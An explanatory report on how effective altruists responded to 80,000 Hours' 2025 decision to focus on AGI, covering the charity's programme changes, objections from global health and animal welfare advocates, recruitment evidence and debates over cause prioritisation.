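# How effective altruists received 80,000 Hours' shift to AGI

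## What did 80,000 Hours change in 2025?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on the answer. They reach different answers, so they work on different problems, which they call "cause areas". Some work in or give to global health. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries, through the charity evaluator GiveWell. Others campaign against factory farming. Others work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many in this last group are longtermists, who think that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral aims.

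80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people, including many outside effective altruism, on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011 when, by the charity's account, both were finishing their studies at Oxford and unsure which careers to choose. Its name is the number of hours in a 40-year career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. Donors fund all its services, which are free to users. It publishes long articles on problems and careers, hosts a podcast of long interviews, and runs a job board and a one-to-one advice service. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours counted 6.6 million visits to the site in 2024, about 5,500 vacancies on the job board and 1,317 advice calls, at a total cost of roughly $10.4 million. Many effective altruists first came to the movement through the charity, so a change in its direction mattered even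 to people with no plans to change jobs.

The charity had ranked the risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but some of its teams acted on that ranking much more than others. Advisers already gave priority to people who wanted to work on AI, while the podcast's hosts still interviewed guests about global health, invertebrates and wild animal suffering.

### The announcement

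On 20 March 2025 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. (Definitions differ, and some of the later argument turns on the difference.)

80,000 Hours gave three reasons for the shift. Staff thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They thought there was still time to influence the outcome, because governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms that will govern AGI. And they thought the charity was well placed to help more people do so.

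80,000 Hours claimed only that AGI by 2030 was "plausible" and called it "far from guaranteed", though commenters still disputed part of the evidence it cited. Its argument holds even if AGI by 2030 is not the most probable outcome, provided the chance is large enough, and early work is sufficiently more valuable than late work, that a careers charity does better by moving people into the field now. The argument also depends on a narrower charity doing more good than a broad one, which is a separate question from anything about AI. 80,000 Hours expected objections on both counts, from people who held different AI timelines (forecasts of when AGI will arrive) or thought advanced AI less dangerous, and from people who preferred its old strategy of covering many cause areas, whatever they believed about AI.

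Staff insisted that their values had not changed. They described the charity as cause-impartial (more often called "cause-neutral"), meaning it is willing to work on whichever problem the evidence favours. An organisation can be impartial in that sense and still spend nearly all its time on one problem.

80,000 Hours made most of the practical changes because it said it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first. It told readers to expect no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI "for the foreseeable future". Staff would do little or no research into careers in other cause areas, and less to build the wider EA community. Existing articles and podcast episodes would stay online, though staff might feature the non-AI articles less prominently. The job board would still list roles in other areas, but with a higher bar. The charity would also go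 ahead with a commercial edition of its career guide, since the text was nearly ready and it already had a book deal.

The goal of "making AGI go well" covered more than AI research. Staff said they would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, rather than by how closely it was related to AI. Biosecurity easily qualifies, because AI may make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen. The charity had also recently updated its material on mirror biology, which concerns organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and gave this as an example of something that might be worth doing even without a direct link to AI. It also said that not everyone trying to maximise the good they do should work on AI.

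80,000 Hours briefly acknowledged in its announcement that it was "taking a bet" that might fail, and that other cause areas would become more neglected as a result. It invited others to fill the gap, for instance by starting an organisation for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security, and pointed to two existing advice services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. It set "a reasonably high threshold" for reversing course. Staff planned to identify signs that would show the strategy was failing, but the announcement did not list any.

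### Programme by programme

80,000 Hours expected the shift to have the most effect where covering other topics took time that could go to AI. Writing an article on malaria takes weeks, whereas adding a malaria job to a job board takes very little time. For the first year or so, the changes roughly matched this expectation.

The podcast needed the largest change. A member of the podcast team wrote in the Forum thread that only about 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024, a little under a third, had focused on AI, and that the team tentatively expected about 80% of releases to do so over the next two years. At the 2024 rate of output, that would leave seven or eight episodes a year on other topics, down from about 26. Later in 2025, the team repeated the 80% figure in *Changes to the 80k podcast* and said it wanted to hire more hosts and release more episodes, which would make the drop in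 non-AI episodes somewhat smaller. The show's description also changed, from conversations about "the world's most pressing problems" in Wiblin and Rodriguez's *80,000 Hours Podcast* to "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence" by June 2026.

The website's writers shifted almost entirely to AI. They built a new section on AI careers, with an article setting out the case that AGI could arrive by 2030. They also profiled dangers beyond the familiar risk of an AI system seeking power for itself: people using AI to seize power, people using it to cause catastrophes, and "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. They also reordered the charity's list of the world's most pressing problems.

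Video was the newest programme and quickly drew the largest audience. The charity had decided in mid-2024, before the announcement, to start the programme, but its head began work only in February 2025 and its channel, AI in Context, launched that July. The first long video explained *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. It drew nearly two million views in a week and had 5.1 million by the time of the 2025 review. By then, largely because of video, people had spent more than twice as many hours with the charity's content in 2025 as in all of 2024. Those hours are hard to compare with earlier ones, though. The podcast team suspected that its YouTube viewers were less engaged than its audience on other platforms.

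One-to-one advice changed less, since the advisers had favoured AI for some time. They raised the bar for accepting applicants and began approaching people who could contribute to AI safety soon. The headhunting team, which sends employers lists of promising candidates, grew much faster. It ran 129 searches in all of 2024. According to De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, a post of August 2026, it ran 187 in a single quarter, for 79 organisations, with a language model drawing up a first list and a human refining it. Its clients are organisations working to make transformative AI go well. ("Transformative AI" is a looser term than AGI, for AI that changes the world on something like the scale of the industrial revolution.)

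The job board has shifted furthest beyond the original plan. In 2025 the higher bar mainly affected roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, and his colleagues kept adding roles in those areas but spent less time looking for them, relied more on outside evaluators, and accepted that they might overlook less established organisations. They also gave more prominence to the roles they thought most useful for AGI.

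In July 2026 Barnes announced, in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate. AI had advanced faster that year than Barnes expected, and the post described "an all-hands-on-deck situation". Biosecurity, nuclear security and EA community building were unaffected. Junior roles in the three affected areas stayed, and Barnes planned to loosen the criteria for them slightly, because Barnes hopes that people who take these jobs will build skills they later use on AI. Barnes acknowledges that the employers see the purpose of the jobs differently.

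Barnes also reported that since the first shift about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, and 8% only or mostly on other roles. This is decent evidence that the July change will not drive away most of the board's users. It is weaker evidence about what they originally wanted, because by then staff had spent a year putting AI roles in front of them. Barnes did not base the decision on these figures, and wrote that even a significant fall in use would not be reason enough to keep listing less promising roles.

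### The focus in 2026

80,000 Hours now expects AGI slightly later than it did when it announced the shift. Until January 2026, the website version of its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), referred to "AGI by 2030". Staff then changed this to "within the next decade" and explained in a footnote that they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period more than a 50% probability. The charity kept its focus on AGI despite this change, and the cut to its job board came about six months later.

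In May 2026, 80,000 Hours set out its strategy again. It now works on "existential-scale issues" from advanced AI, including AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among a few people, and biological weapons that AI makes easier to build. It considers these the most pressing problems in the world "by a considerable margin". The charity still calls itself cause-neutral, and says it would change its priorities and activities if it no longer thought making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem.

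Meanwhile the organisation had grown to 50 staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025, with 12 in career services (advice, job board and headhunting), seven on the podcast, six on the website and four on video. The shift cannot explain much of the growth, since headcount had already risen by 53% between 2022 and 2024. Penguin published the new edition of the career guide in late May 2026. It is still about how to have a fulfilling career that does good, but adds two chapters on AI, one about its effects on the job market and one arguing that it is the most pressing issue facing society. Penguin advertises the book as a guide to an "AI-proof career". By November the charity was also addressing people who don't intend to change jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) suggested seven projects for them, reasoning that politicians would act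 if voters cared enough about the danger.

A casual visitor to the website could miss much of this change. In September 2026 the menu above 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the "core problems", next to loss of control over AI and engineered pandemics. The charity has kept its old material available, as it promised, but a subject's place in the menu doesn't mean that anyone is still writing about it.

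In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours said the shift had "gone well internally". It reported that staff had more energy and that teams had actually changed what they worked on. This assessment, made within months of the announcement, covers morale and follow-through but not whether more people now do useful work on AI than would have done otherwise. The charity also warned that the review was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", partly because it was short and difficulties are harder to write about clearly.

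Late in 2025, listeners complained that the podcast had become narrow and repetitive. A member of the podcast team agreed that the show had "swung too far" from what its audience used to like, and promised a wider range of topics and more unexpected guests. Website visits also fell in 2025, which staff attributed mainly to a cut in marketing. The job board did better. The charity surveyed 91 organisations and found around 181 new placements that it could credit to the board. The median employer rated the board 8 out of 10 as a source of applicants, the same as in 2024, although more weak candidates were now applying through it.

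## What did people in global health and animal welfare object to?

Several people who spoke up for other causes in the Forum thread agreed that AI was a serious danger, and one worked on it full time. They objected mainly to what 80,000 Hours would stop doing, and some also objected to how it had announced the shift.

### Tone

Nick Laing, who works in global health, felt "a little sad and confused". Laing thought it insensitive for such a large organisation to publish an upbeat post with almost no recognition that its decision would hurt people, and drafted a few sentences that staff could have used to admit that the decision might seem to sideline many people's work and that the charity could easily be wrong. A week earlier, Laing would have recommended 80,000 Hours to anyone thinking about their future, while mentioning that it leaned a bit too far towards AI. Now honesty seemed to require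 sending them elsewhere.

Niel Bowerman, the charity's chief executive, apologised for the hurt. Bowerman had come to EA through global health and was grateful to the people working on it, but stood by the decision. Bowerman wrote that the charity existed to solve the most pressing problems and "not to get people into EA". Laing thanked Bowerman and pointed out that 80,000 Hours gets a great many people into EA whether or not it means to. Laing thought staff had left the most important consequences out of the announcement's section on what the shift meant for other causes. They had not mentioned that some members would feel a leading organisation no longer served them, that 80,000 Hours sets the tone for the whole movement, or that fewer people might join.

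Manuel Allgaier, another commenter, disagreed with Laing. Allgaier found the post clear and sober, and thought the charity should do whatever it expects to have the most impact, even if something else would be better for the EA community. But Arden Koehler, who runs the website and had reviewed the post before it went out, accepted the criticism. Koehler had concentrated on making the post short and clear, and wished it had shown more of the thought that staff had given to the costs. The more detailed plans that Bowerman published on 4 April included a statement that so much preventable suffering and death was "an unspeakable travesty". The charity quickly conceded the point about tone, which it could do without changing anything else, but Laing's list of missing consequences was harder to answer.

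### Fewer ways into the movement

The best evidence on how people come to EA is the EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs every couple of years. Sleegers and Moss found in *EA Survey 2022* that 13.5% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, second only to personal contacts. In the 2024 survey, the share was 15.8% overall and about a quarter among the newest members. 80,000 Hours noted in its own review that 59% of respondents in 2024 named the charity as important for their getting involved, more than named anything else.

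These figures are somewhat inflated, because 80,000 Hours invites its own audience to take the survey. Without the people who came to the 2024 survey that way, the 15.8% falls to 11.5% and the 59% to 53%, which are still large shares for one organisation.

None of this measures the effect of the shift, because people filled in the 2024 survey before the announcement. Rethink Priorities published the results on recruitment four days after the announcement. There does not seem to have been a survey since. A reader of Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which summarised a later batch of the 2024 results, asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

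There are mostly guesses about how the shift would affect recruitment. In March 2025, Koehler guessed that the number of people who join EA because of 80,000 Hours would fall "at least slightly". University groups might hesitate to recommend the charity to members with no interest in AI, and Koehler had already abandoned an update to an article on building the movement. But the site would still link to EA events and use EA ideas to explain why AI matters. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", but one worth taking.

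David Moss, who works on the survey, predicted that the number of people first hearing of EA through 80,000 Hours would most likely fall by less than 30% by the next survey, because many of them find the charity without any outreach. Sleegers and Moss found that the largest group in the 2022 data had searched for something like "ethical careers", and the website will still be there for people who search. A commenter replied that someone who makes the same search in 2027 and finds only recent material on AI may conclude that EA is about AI, and leave. The next survey may not clearly show the effect of the shift to AGI, since 80,000 Hours also cut its marketing budget in 2025, from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

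### Would a narrower site even recruit more people for AI?

Some critics thought the shift could work against its own goal. Håkon Harnes pointed out that newcomers often enter EA through a cause that is easier to grasp, such as global health, and become interested in AI later. The commenter who had managed the French translation of the career guide followed this path. This person found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good with a career, would have skipped a site about AI, and by 2024 was giving more to AI than to any other cause. This is only one case, but Rethink Priorities had found in earlier surveys that about 60% of longtermists used to put a different cause first.

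Koehler agreed that the shift might shrink the audience, though it might also attract new people, such as older readers who had not responded to the old message. Koehler's main answer was that some careers do so much more good than others that a smaller audience could still achieve more.

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. A broad careers site has 1,000 readers, of whom 20 enter AI work and 20 enter other causes. A narrow site has 800 readers, of whom 28 enter AI work and 4 enter other causes. Narrowing the site adds 8 AI careers and loses 16 others, so it does more good only if an AI career is worth more than twice as much as one of the others. If an AI career is worth 1.5 and each other career is worth 1, the broad site totals 50 and the narrow site 46. If an AI career is worth 3, the broad site totals 80 and the narrow site 88.

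Now suppose that a quarter of the people who enter other causes later move to AI. The broad site then leads to 25 people in AI and 15 in other causes, and the narrow site to 29 and 3. Narrowing now does more good only if an AI career is worth more than three times as much as a career in another cause.

Someone who shares Koehler's view of careers may think even three times is a low bar, but anyone who thinks work on AI and work on factory farming are about equally valuable will reject the narrow site in both versions. Laing also suspected that a broader site, with AI still as its top cause, would recruit more people for AI. If so, the narrow site would recruit fewer people both for AI and for other causes, and would be the worse choice however much more an AI career is worth.

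### Putting one cause first

A Forum user called zdgroff, who worked on AI full time and is mostly persuaded of longtermism, argued that there is too much uncertainty about which cause comes first for a central EA organisation to commit entirely to one, particularly an organisation that attracts people through a general interest in doing good. Readers gave this comment a score of 158, about three times the score of Laing's.

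zdgroff objected partly on philosophical grounds, arguing that ranking existential risk above global health and animal welfare seems to require longtermism and perhaps also fanaticism (letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide what to do). zdgroff thought a movement should give some weight to causes that require neither, and noted that 80,000 Hours itself had written that factory farming may be the greatest moral mistake humanity is now making. zdgroff also argued that shorter timelines do not by themselves make AGI more dangerous.

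Other commenters denied that caring about existential risk requires longtermism. Robi Rahman replied that if AI might kill everyone alive, people have reason enough to care without any theory about the distant future. zdgroff accepted that as a way of persuading people, but was asking which cause does the most good per dollar or per career. Michael Dickens agreed with zdgroff that existential risk probably isn't the top cause without longtermism "or something like it", because campaigns against factory farming look much more cost-effective in the near term, and GiveWell's top charities probably do too.

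Greg Colbourn disputed this with a rough estimate that campaigning for a pause in AI development might cost a few billion dollars for each year of delay, or about a dollar per year of healthy life. The arithmetic is fine, since there are about eight billion people, but the estimate assumes that the money would buy the delay and that everyone would otherwise have died. People disagree about both assumptions.

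Koehler's reply to zdgroff was that the risks from AGI are high enough to put first without any fanaticism, though doing so may require some concern for future beings. This answers one version of the worry. If the chance of catastrophe is, say, one in ten, then people who take it seriously are not staking everything on a remote possibility. But any one career has a far smaller chance of being what prevents the catastrophe, and a critic could still call it fanatical to let that smaller chance outweigh lives that the same person could save fairly reliably elsewhere. (Voting in a large election has the same structure, and few people think voters are fanatics.)

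zdgroff found Koehler's position reasonable and disagreed "but not strongly". It turned out that both of them considered AI risk the most pressing problem, as their best guess. They differed over how far an organisation should hedge against its own best guess, and better evidence about AI might not bring them together on that.

zdgroff also made an empirical claim, that about 30% of effective altruists would not have joined had the movement not focused on their top cause. The figure is real. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported that 31.5% of respondents thought it more likely than not that they would have stayed away, while 57.2% thought they probably or certainly would have joined anyway. It comes from a supplementary survey of about 600 people, taken in December 2023 and January 2024, and not everyone answered every question.

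However, the figure does not fully support zdgroff's argument. The question was about a movement "not significantly engaged" with the respondent's favourite cause, and EA is still engaged with global health and animal welfare despite 80,000 Hours' shift. Some of the 31.5% presumably had AI as their favourite cause, so the shift would not have put them off. Most respondents also said that EA's general ideas had mattered more to them than its specific causes. Finally, the survey covered only members, not people who never joined, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

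The evidence is clearer on whether 80,000 Hours now differs from the movement it recruits for. Ballan reports that about 70% of some 1,850 respondents in 2024 rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health. On average, respondents would give 35% of EA's resources to longtermist causes, 37% to helping people in the near term and 24% to animals. Few of them, then, would want the whole movement to shift to AGI as 80,000 Hours has. But a movement can divide its resources evenly while each of its organisations specialises. Koehler made roughly this defence, noting that 80,000 Hours had long ranked existential risks higher than the community did while EA as a whole went on supporting other work.

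### Animals in a future that humans control

People who work on animal welfare also worried that the charity would do harm if it succeeded. A commenter in the 80,000 Hours thread admired the boldness of the shift but expected it to make the world worse. Much AI safety work aims to keep humans in control of advanced AI. Humans farm animals on a vast scale, and a powerful AI that obeyed them could fix humanity's present values in place for a very long time, which people in the field call "value lock-in". The commenter thought that hundreds of trillions of animals might then suffer. Cultured meat might not prevent this, because many people may insist on meat from an animal even when the substitute is identical, much as some prefer art made by humans.

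The commenter also argued that civilisation today probably contains more suffering than happiness if farmed animals are counted, so spreading it across the galaxy could be worse than extinction.

Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that staff talk about "making AGI go well" partly for this reason. They worry about harmful values being locked in, as well as about extinction and humans losing power, and the new strategy covers all three. Fenwick granted that people may be doing too little about lock-in, was unsure how much anyone can do about it, and thought it worth more effort to find out.

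That is a fair answer to the point about lock-in, although it doesn't commit the charity to any particular amount of work on animals. It doesn't address the commenter's bleaker claim. If a future under human control would contain more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction could do harm unless people also start treating animals better, and a career spent preventing extinction won't necessarily bring about that change.

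The two also disagreed about whether ordinary animal and health work might indirectly make the future with AI go better. The commenter thought it might, since an AI could learn its values from ours, so we should make as much moral progress as possible before then. Fenwick doubted this, writing that even halving malaria deaths within a year would not noticeably improve an AI's values, and that the reason to save those lives is that they are worth saving.

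Animal advocates also stood to lose publicity as the podcast cut back on topics other than AI. One listener said an interview about insects had greatly influenced work in that field, and guessed that most people moved to act by such episodes would not have worked on AI instead. If so, dropping an episode like that does considerable harm to animal advocacy and only frees up staff time for AI.

### A separate organisation

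Many of these problems would have been smaller if the charity had started something new for AI and kept 80,000 Hours as it was. A commenter known as Rocky, who was convinced that the new direction was valuable, wanted an AI-focused spin-off or sister organisation, with at least a lean version of the old service kept under the old name. Anyone else would find it very hard to rebuild thirteen years of refinement, a high place in search results and people's trust. Harnes also asked about a separate brand, and worried that if AI levelled off at something impressive but not transformative, people might distrust 80,000 Hours for years.

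Fenwick said staff had considered a separate AI website and might still build one. Koehler leaned towards changing the existing site, because a new one would take time to build and longer to find an audience, and staff thought it was urgent. Koehler also thought that a charity willing to follow the evidence to any cause should tell its readers which cause it considers most pressing. Koehler accepted that slow progress in AI would embarrass the charity, but thought it would probably be good for the world.

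Another commenter in the 80,000 Hours thread put the case for the old service as a short argument:

- Effective altruism should have at least one organisation that gives career advice across cause areas.
- If there should be such an organisation, it should be 80,000 Hours.
- So 80,000 Hours should give career advice across cause areas.

Somebody replied with a similar argument for the opposite conclusion. They said there should already be at least one organisation that gives excellent career advice on AI risk, and that 80,000 Hours should focus on AI because its experienced staff could provide this advice sooner than anyone else.

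Both arguments are valid, and their premises are compatible. But 80,000 Hours said it had too few staff to do both jobs, so it had to choose. The second commenter suggested comparing the two gaps by asking which would matter more over the next one to three years and which another organisation could fill more easily. The first commenter answered that the charity's history and brand made it especially suited to general advice. That is true, but the same brand and audience are also useful for recruiting people to work on AI, so they don't settle which job it should choose.

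Another commenter thought the general gap was easier to fill, because a new career advice service can grow if there are advisers, people who want advice and donors willing to pay. By contrast, there is little room for more than one EA Forum, so whoever runs it has a special duty to share it among causes. The commenter would still have liked 80,000 Hours to give more notice.

The announcement had already pointed readers to two other services. Barnes said that, roughly, 80,000 Hours covered existential risks, Probably Good leaned towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covered animal welfare. All three offered one-to-one advice. Probably Good also gave general career advice and listed job boards for people who want to do good. One commenter who had been reluctant to recommend its website found it much improved. Laing, however, called the alternatives "minnows" beside 80,000 Hours,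 and Rocky doubted that smaller and newer projects could fill the gap in the short term. It is unclear whether either service has since grown enough to prove them wrong.

The charity may have made this harder by keeping its general name and its old pages. One commenter wanted a clearer change of brand so that nobody would assume 80,000 Hours was still looking after careers in global health. The French translator wanted the opposite, to avoid putting newcomers off. Staff chose to keep the general careers branding. Under their April plans, most new visitors would still be sent to the career guide first, and advisers who lacked expertise in a promising applicant's field would refer the applicant elsewhere. The charity's advice is also not only for people who expect AGI soon. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice* (2026), Todd, who wrote the guide, discusses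 futures that range from AGI by 2029 to decades without much progress, and explains why not everyone needs to plan for the earliest date.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and supports local groups, responded the day after the announcement. Oscar Howie, its chief of staff, wrote that CEA would keep its "principles-first" approach, which means promoting EA's way of thinking without tying it to one cause. He described 80,000 Hours' shift as an application of those principles, whatever the two organisations' disagreements over details, and said CEA would help fill the gaps. A week later, CEA published a strategy for building up the EA community.

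Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that engagement with CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline, without a disproportionate rise in costs. So the movement did not shrink as some critics feared, at least in the first nine months after the shift. We can't tell from this growth how many people 80,000 Hours would have brought in if it had stayed broad. Conferences and local groups also don't replace a careers service, so someone who wants detailed advice on working in malaria control still has to find Probably Good or something like it.

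## Does the focus narrow thinking and steer young people?

Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, worried that the shift would lead effective altruists to stop asking which problem matters most. The charity had spent years teaching people to compare problems, which Reardon regards as the core of effective altruism. In an essay after the announcement, he argued that 80,000 Hours was now effectively telling people that the comparison was finished and that only the details of AI work remained.

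### Means and ends

Reardon worried about how organisations that played down their links with EA to win allies would be changed by those allies, though he didn't object to the tactic itself or to people working on AI. "AI safety" can mean anything from preventing human extinction to making chatbots less racist, and Reardon thinks much of it is trivial compared with the dangers that first drew effective altruists to the subject. An organisation that works on the smaller problems gains credibility, good staff and contacts in government, which its founders plan to use against the larger dangers once they see how. Reardon compared them to an idealistic young politician who makes one compromise after another and never acts on those ideals.

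His evidence for this was thin. He described a retreat where three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, when he would have expected around 70%, but he labelled the story as fictionalised. He also said he had met impressive people who had finished a course run by BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work, but seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. He did not think the movement had reached a crisis.

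Reardon wanted anyone who claims that an AI project does the most good to periodically look hard at factory farming, and at mothers burying their children, and explain why the project matters more. The comparison is useful even for someone who is certain to stay in AI. For example, a policy researcher who tries to reduce the burden of regulation on small AI developers would have to explain how that work makes a catastrophe less likely to justify choosing it over relieving such concrete suffering, and may find that it doesn't.

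A commenter added three ways in which people who seek influence for a good cause can lose sight of it:

- They keep the goal but never stop gathering influence, because there is always more to gather and nobody can be sure that the critical moment has come.
- Their values change in small steps. The commenter borrowed a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Gandhi takes a pill that makes him slightly more willing to murder, which makes him more willing to take the next pill. Something similar happens when an organisation hires outsiders for their connections, and the staff who care most about extinction dislike the new culture and leave.
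- They follow status. Effective altruists admire people who work to reduce existential risk, but the wider world admires prestigious jobs and work on whatever is in the news.

The commenter guessed that the last was the most common. Reardon thought all three were happening and made each other worse. The three fit think tanks and lobby groups better than a careers website, though 80,000 Hours helps staff those organisations.

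### Koehler's reply

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours shared several of these worries but thought Reardon had misread the shift. No organisation can aim at "the good" directly, so it needs a proxy, a more definite goal that it expects to lead to good results. The old proxy at 80,000 Hours was career changes, not necessarily within one cause. The new one is people working to make AGI go well. Koehler said that staff were still trying to do as much good as possible and had changed only the means.

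Koehler knew this might sound like lip service and gave examples from inside the charity. The web team's strategy was to make readers more aware of what AI might do, more inclined to think as effective altruists do, and better placed in their careers. Thinking as effective altruists do includes being impartial, giving more weight to bigger problems, and asking what one extra person would add. Koehler was also considering a fourth aim, tactical sophistication about AI. Pursuing all these aims makes the site more complicated and puts some readers off. Koehler thought it was worth it, because otherwise people might jump into any job with "AI safety" in its name without asking whether the job helps.

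Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, had meanwhile spent several weeks working out which problems within AI are most pressing. The candidates included AI-assisted coups, catastrophically misaligned AI systems, and the rights and welfare of digital minds. Staff argued about how much these differ in importance, and about whether good policies on AI rights must be in place before AI becomes very powerful, since bad early policies might be hard to undo. Koehler wrote that the analysis "is not done".

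I take the examples to answer a good part of the charge, if a reader accepts them as typical.

 

Staff spend weeks comparing the importance of coups and digital minds, so the focus on AGI has not stopped them from thinking. Koehler was as worried as Reardon about careers that are about safety in name only.

But Reardon also wanted people to compare AI with malaria and factory farming, and none of Koehler's examples does that. A proxy is only useful while someone checks that it still leads to the good. Under the old proxy, advisers did some of that checking routinely. When they met someone with a gift for animal advocacy, they had to ask whether that person would do more good there. They face that question less often now that the charity does so little research into other careers.

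80,000 Hours promises to change its priorities if AI stops being the most pressing problem. Its staff follow AI closely, so they would probably notice if the danger shrank, but they would be less likely to notice if another problem grew or became much easier to solve. They could reply that AI is so much more pressing than other problems that frequent checks would waste time, which is reasonable if they are right about how much more pressing it is.

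Reardon replied that organisations have to choose whether to emphasise the method or the conclusion. He said everyone seemed to be rushing to promote the conclusion, and asked who was left to promote the method. He doubted that even Koehler, whom he admires, could do both.

### MacAskill's longer list

William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, agreed that very few people were still looking for new problems to work on, though he thought this was mostly because they were busy. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) rejected two views he had come across: that EA has done its job by drawing attention to AI and can now fade away, and that it should go back to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving.

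He proposed that EA take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including problems that "AI safety" usually leaves out, such as AI welfare, the character that companies give their AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, human coups and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising to 30% or more, and that such causes should make up at least 30% of introductory courses. Technical safety researchers already have training fellowships, and some employers offer starting packages worth around $1 million a year, but there is almost no way to start a career working on many of the other problems.

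MacAskill agreed with Koehler that focusing on AI is not a departure from EA. He said he had not switched from EA to AI, but was doing what EA's principles recommend in a changing world. He compared the movement to Y Combinator, an investor that will back start-ups in any industry but had recently, he thought, given about 90% of its places to AI companies, though the only source he could find gave a figure of over 50%. He wanted 80,000 Hours to publish more about the neglected problems, but thought it had already gone a long way towards doing so.

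MacAskill was closer to Reardon on the need to keep searching. When a commenter pointed out that EA was doing plenty of good without new ideas, he answered that social movements tend to get stuck on old priorities, as environmentalists did in opposing nuclear power. A movement could also get stuck on AI. MacAskill partly guards against this by treating his focus as a plan for the next five years, and he thinks it would be a mistake for everyone in EA to adopt an AI-centred view. Still, most of the problems he adds are about AI, so his list is more useful for Koehler's kind of comparison than for Reardon's.

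In 2026 Reardon started a project to revive in-person EA communities. He called the professional, less ideological AI safety field "an emphatically worthwhile experiment", but feared that it put means above ends. He praised people who "believe in the tools more than the conclusions". A commenter who doesn't work on AI replied that no stable community can put the tools first while treating AI safety as a settled conclusion.

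Strictly speaking it can, since people can be confident of an answer and still be willing to give it up. The commenter's practical point, that conferences and other EA events now offer less to people outside AI, is harder to dismiss. Those people have less reason to attend, and they are the ones best placed to notice if the movement has made a mistake. The commenter also wrote that funding for other causes had "dried up", but admitted overstating this after someone listed counterexamples, such as the funder Coefficient Giving adding $175 million to an existing $100 million for GiveWell for 2026.

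### University groups

Students often meet effective altruism before they have chosen a career or a cause. An organiser of the University of Chicago's group wrote in the 80,000 Hours thread that it had always asked people finishing its introductory course to sign up for the charity's one-to-one advice. In the previous term, the organisers had already felt uncomfortable presenting the service as good for all kinds of EA careers, because they knew it leaned towards AI. After the announcement, they expected to stop asking people to sign up.

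A former organiser from the same university thought the shift was a net loss for student groups. The organiser described a call with an adviser as a "powerful carrot", even though the charity turned many applicants down, and said students learned a lot from the application exercises. The organiser thought groups would now need somewhere else to send members who had not chosen a cause.

One commenter replied that the new arrangement was at least clearer, since students could now opt in or out of the focus on AI. Another answered that 80,000 Hours had given an impression of openness under the old arrangement, but now that "all roads lead to AI", sending a student there felt like "a bit of a bait and switch". A third disagreed, arguing that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was far better to be honest about them than to keep up an appearance of neutrality.

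The third commenter is right about what the charity owes its readers. An organiser can also avoid the bait and switch by telling students what to expect. Staff suggested this, along with offering students several advice services. But an explanation only helps the students who see it. The charity has kept its general name and a menu that still lists other causes, and few 19-year-olds read strategy documents before booking a call. Undecided students who do know about the focus still need someone to talk to. One group had solved that problem by running its own mandatory career conversations, using a worksheet copied from 80,000 Hours.

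MacAskill thought a larger change on campuses, where AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups, was probably a mistake, at least in its extent. If a typical member is 20 and needs three years to start contributing to AI safety, someone who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028 at the earliest, too late to help if AGI arrives very soon. Many of the other problems on his list would still matter by then. He also saw a strong argument for the change, since interest in AI safety is booming and student groups can take advantage of it. He would prefer campuses to have both kinds of group.

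### Notice and pressure

BiologyTranslated, a Forum user who had not yet started university, accepted in *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* that the shift might be justified, but objected that the charity had made it without public consultation or warning. BiologyTranslated also thought that advice centred on AI could leave "impressionable young people" feeling pressured or alienated. The charity's coaching had helped BiologyTranslated move from clinical medicine towards biosecurity. BiologyTranslated put the chance of never joining EA at more than 50% if the charity had offered only AI advice at the time.

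One commenter replied that EA had in practice been about AI for years, and that "blatant honesty" made it easier for young people to form their own opinions. This changed BiologyTranslated's view slightly. Another commenter, who disliked the shift, asked what a warning in December would have achieved if the change was coming in March anyway. BiologyTranslated answered that other advice services could have used the time to prepare, and student groups could have found somewhere else to send people.

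That is a good argument for giving notice but a weaker one for consulting the movement, since an independent charity doesn't need the movement's permission to change its strategy. Urgency is not much of an excuse for the lack of notice, since Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours wrote in the announcement thread that the charity had been talking about this for more than a year.

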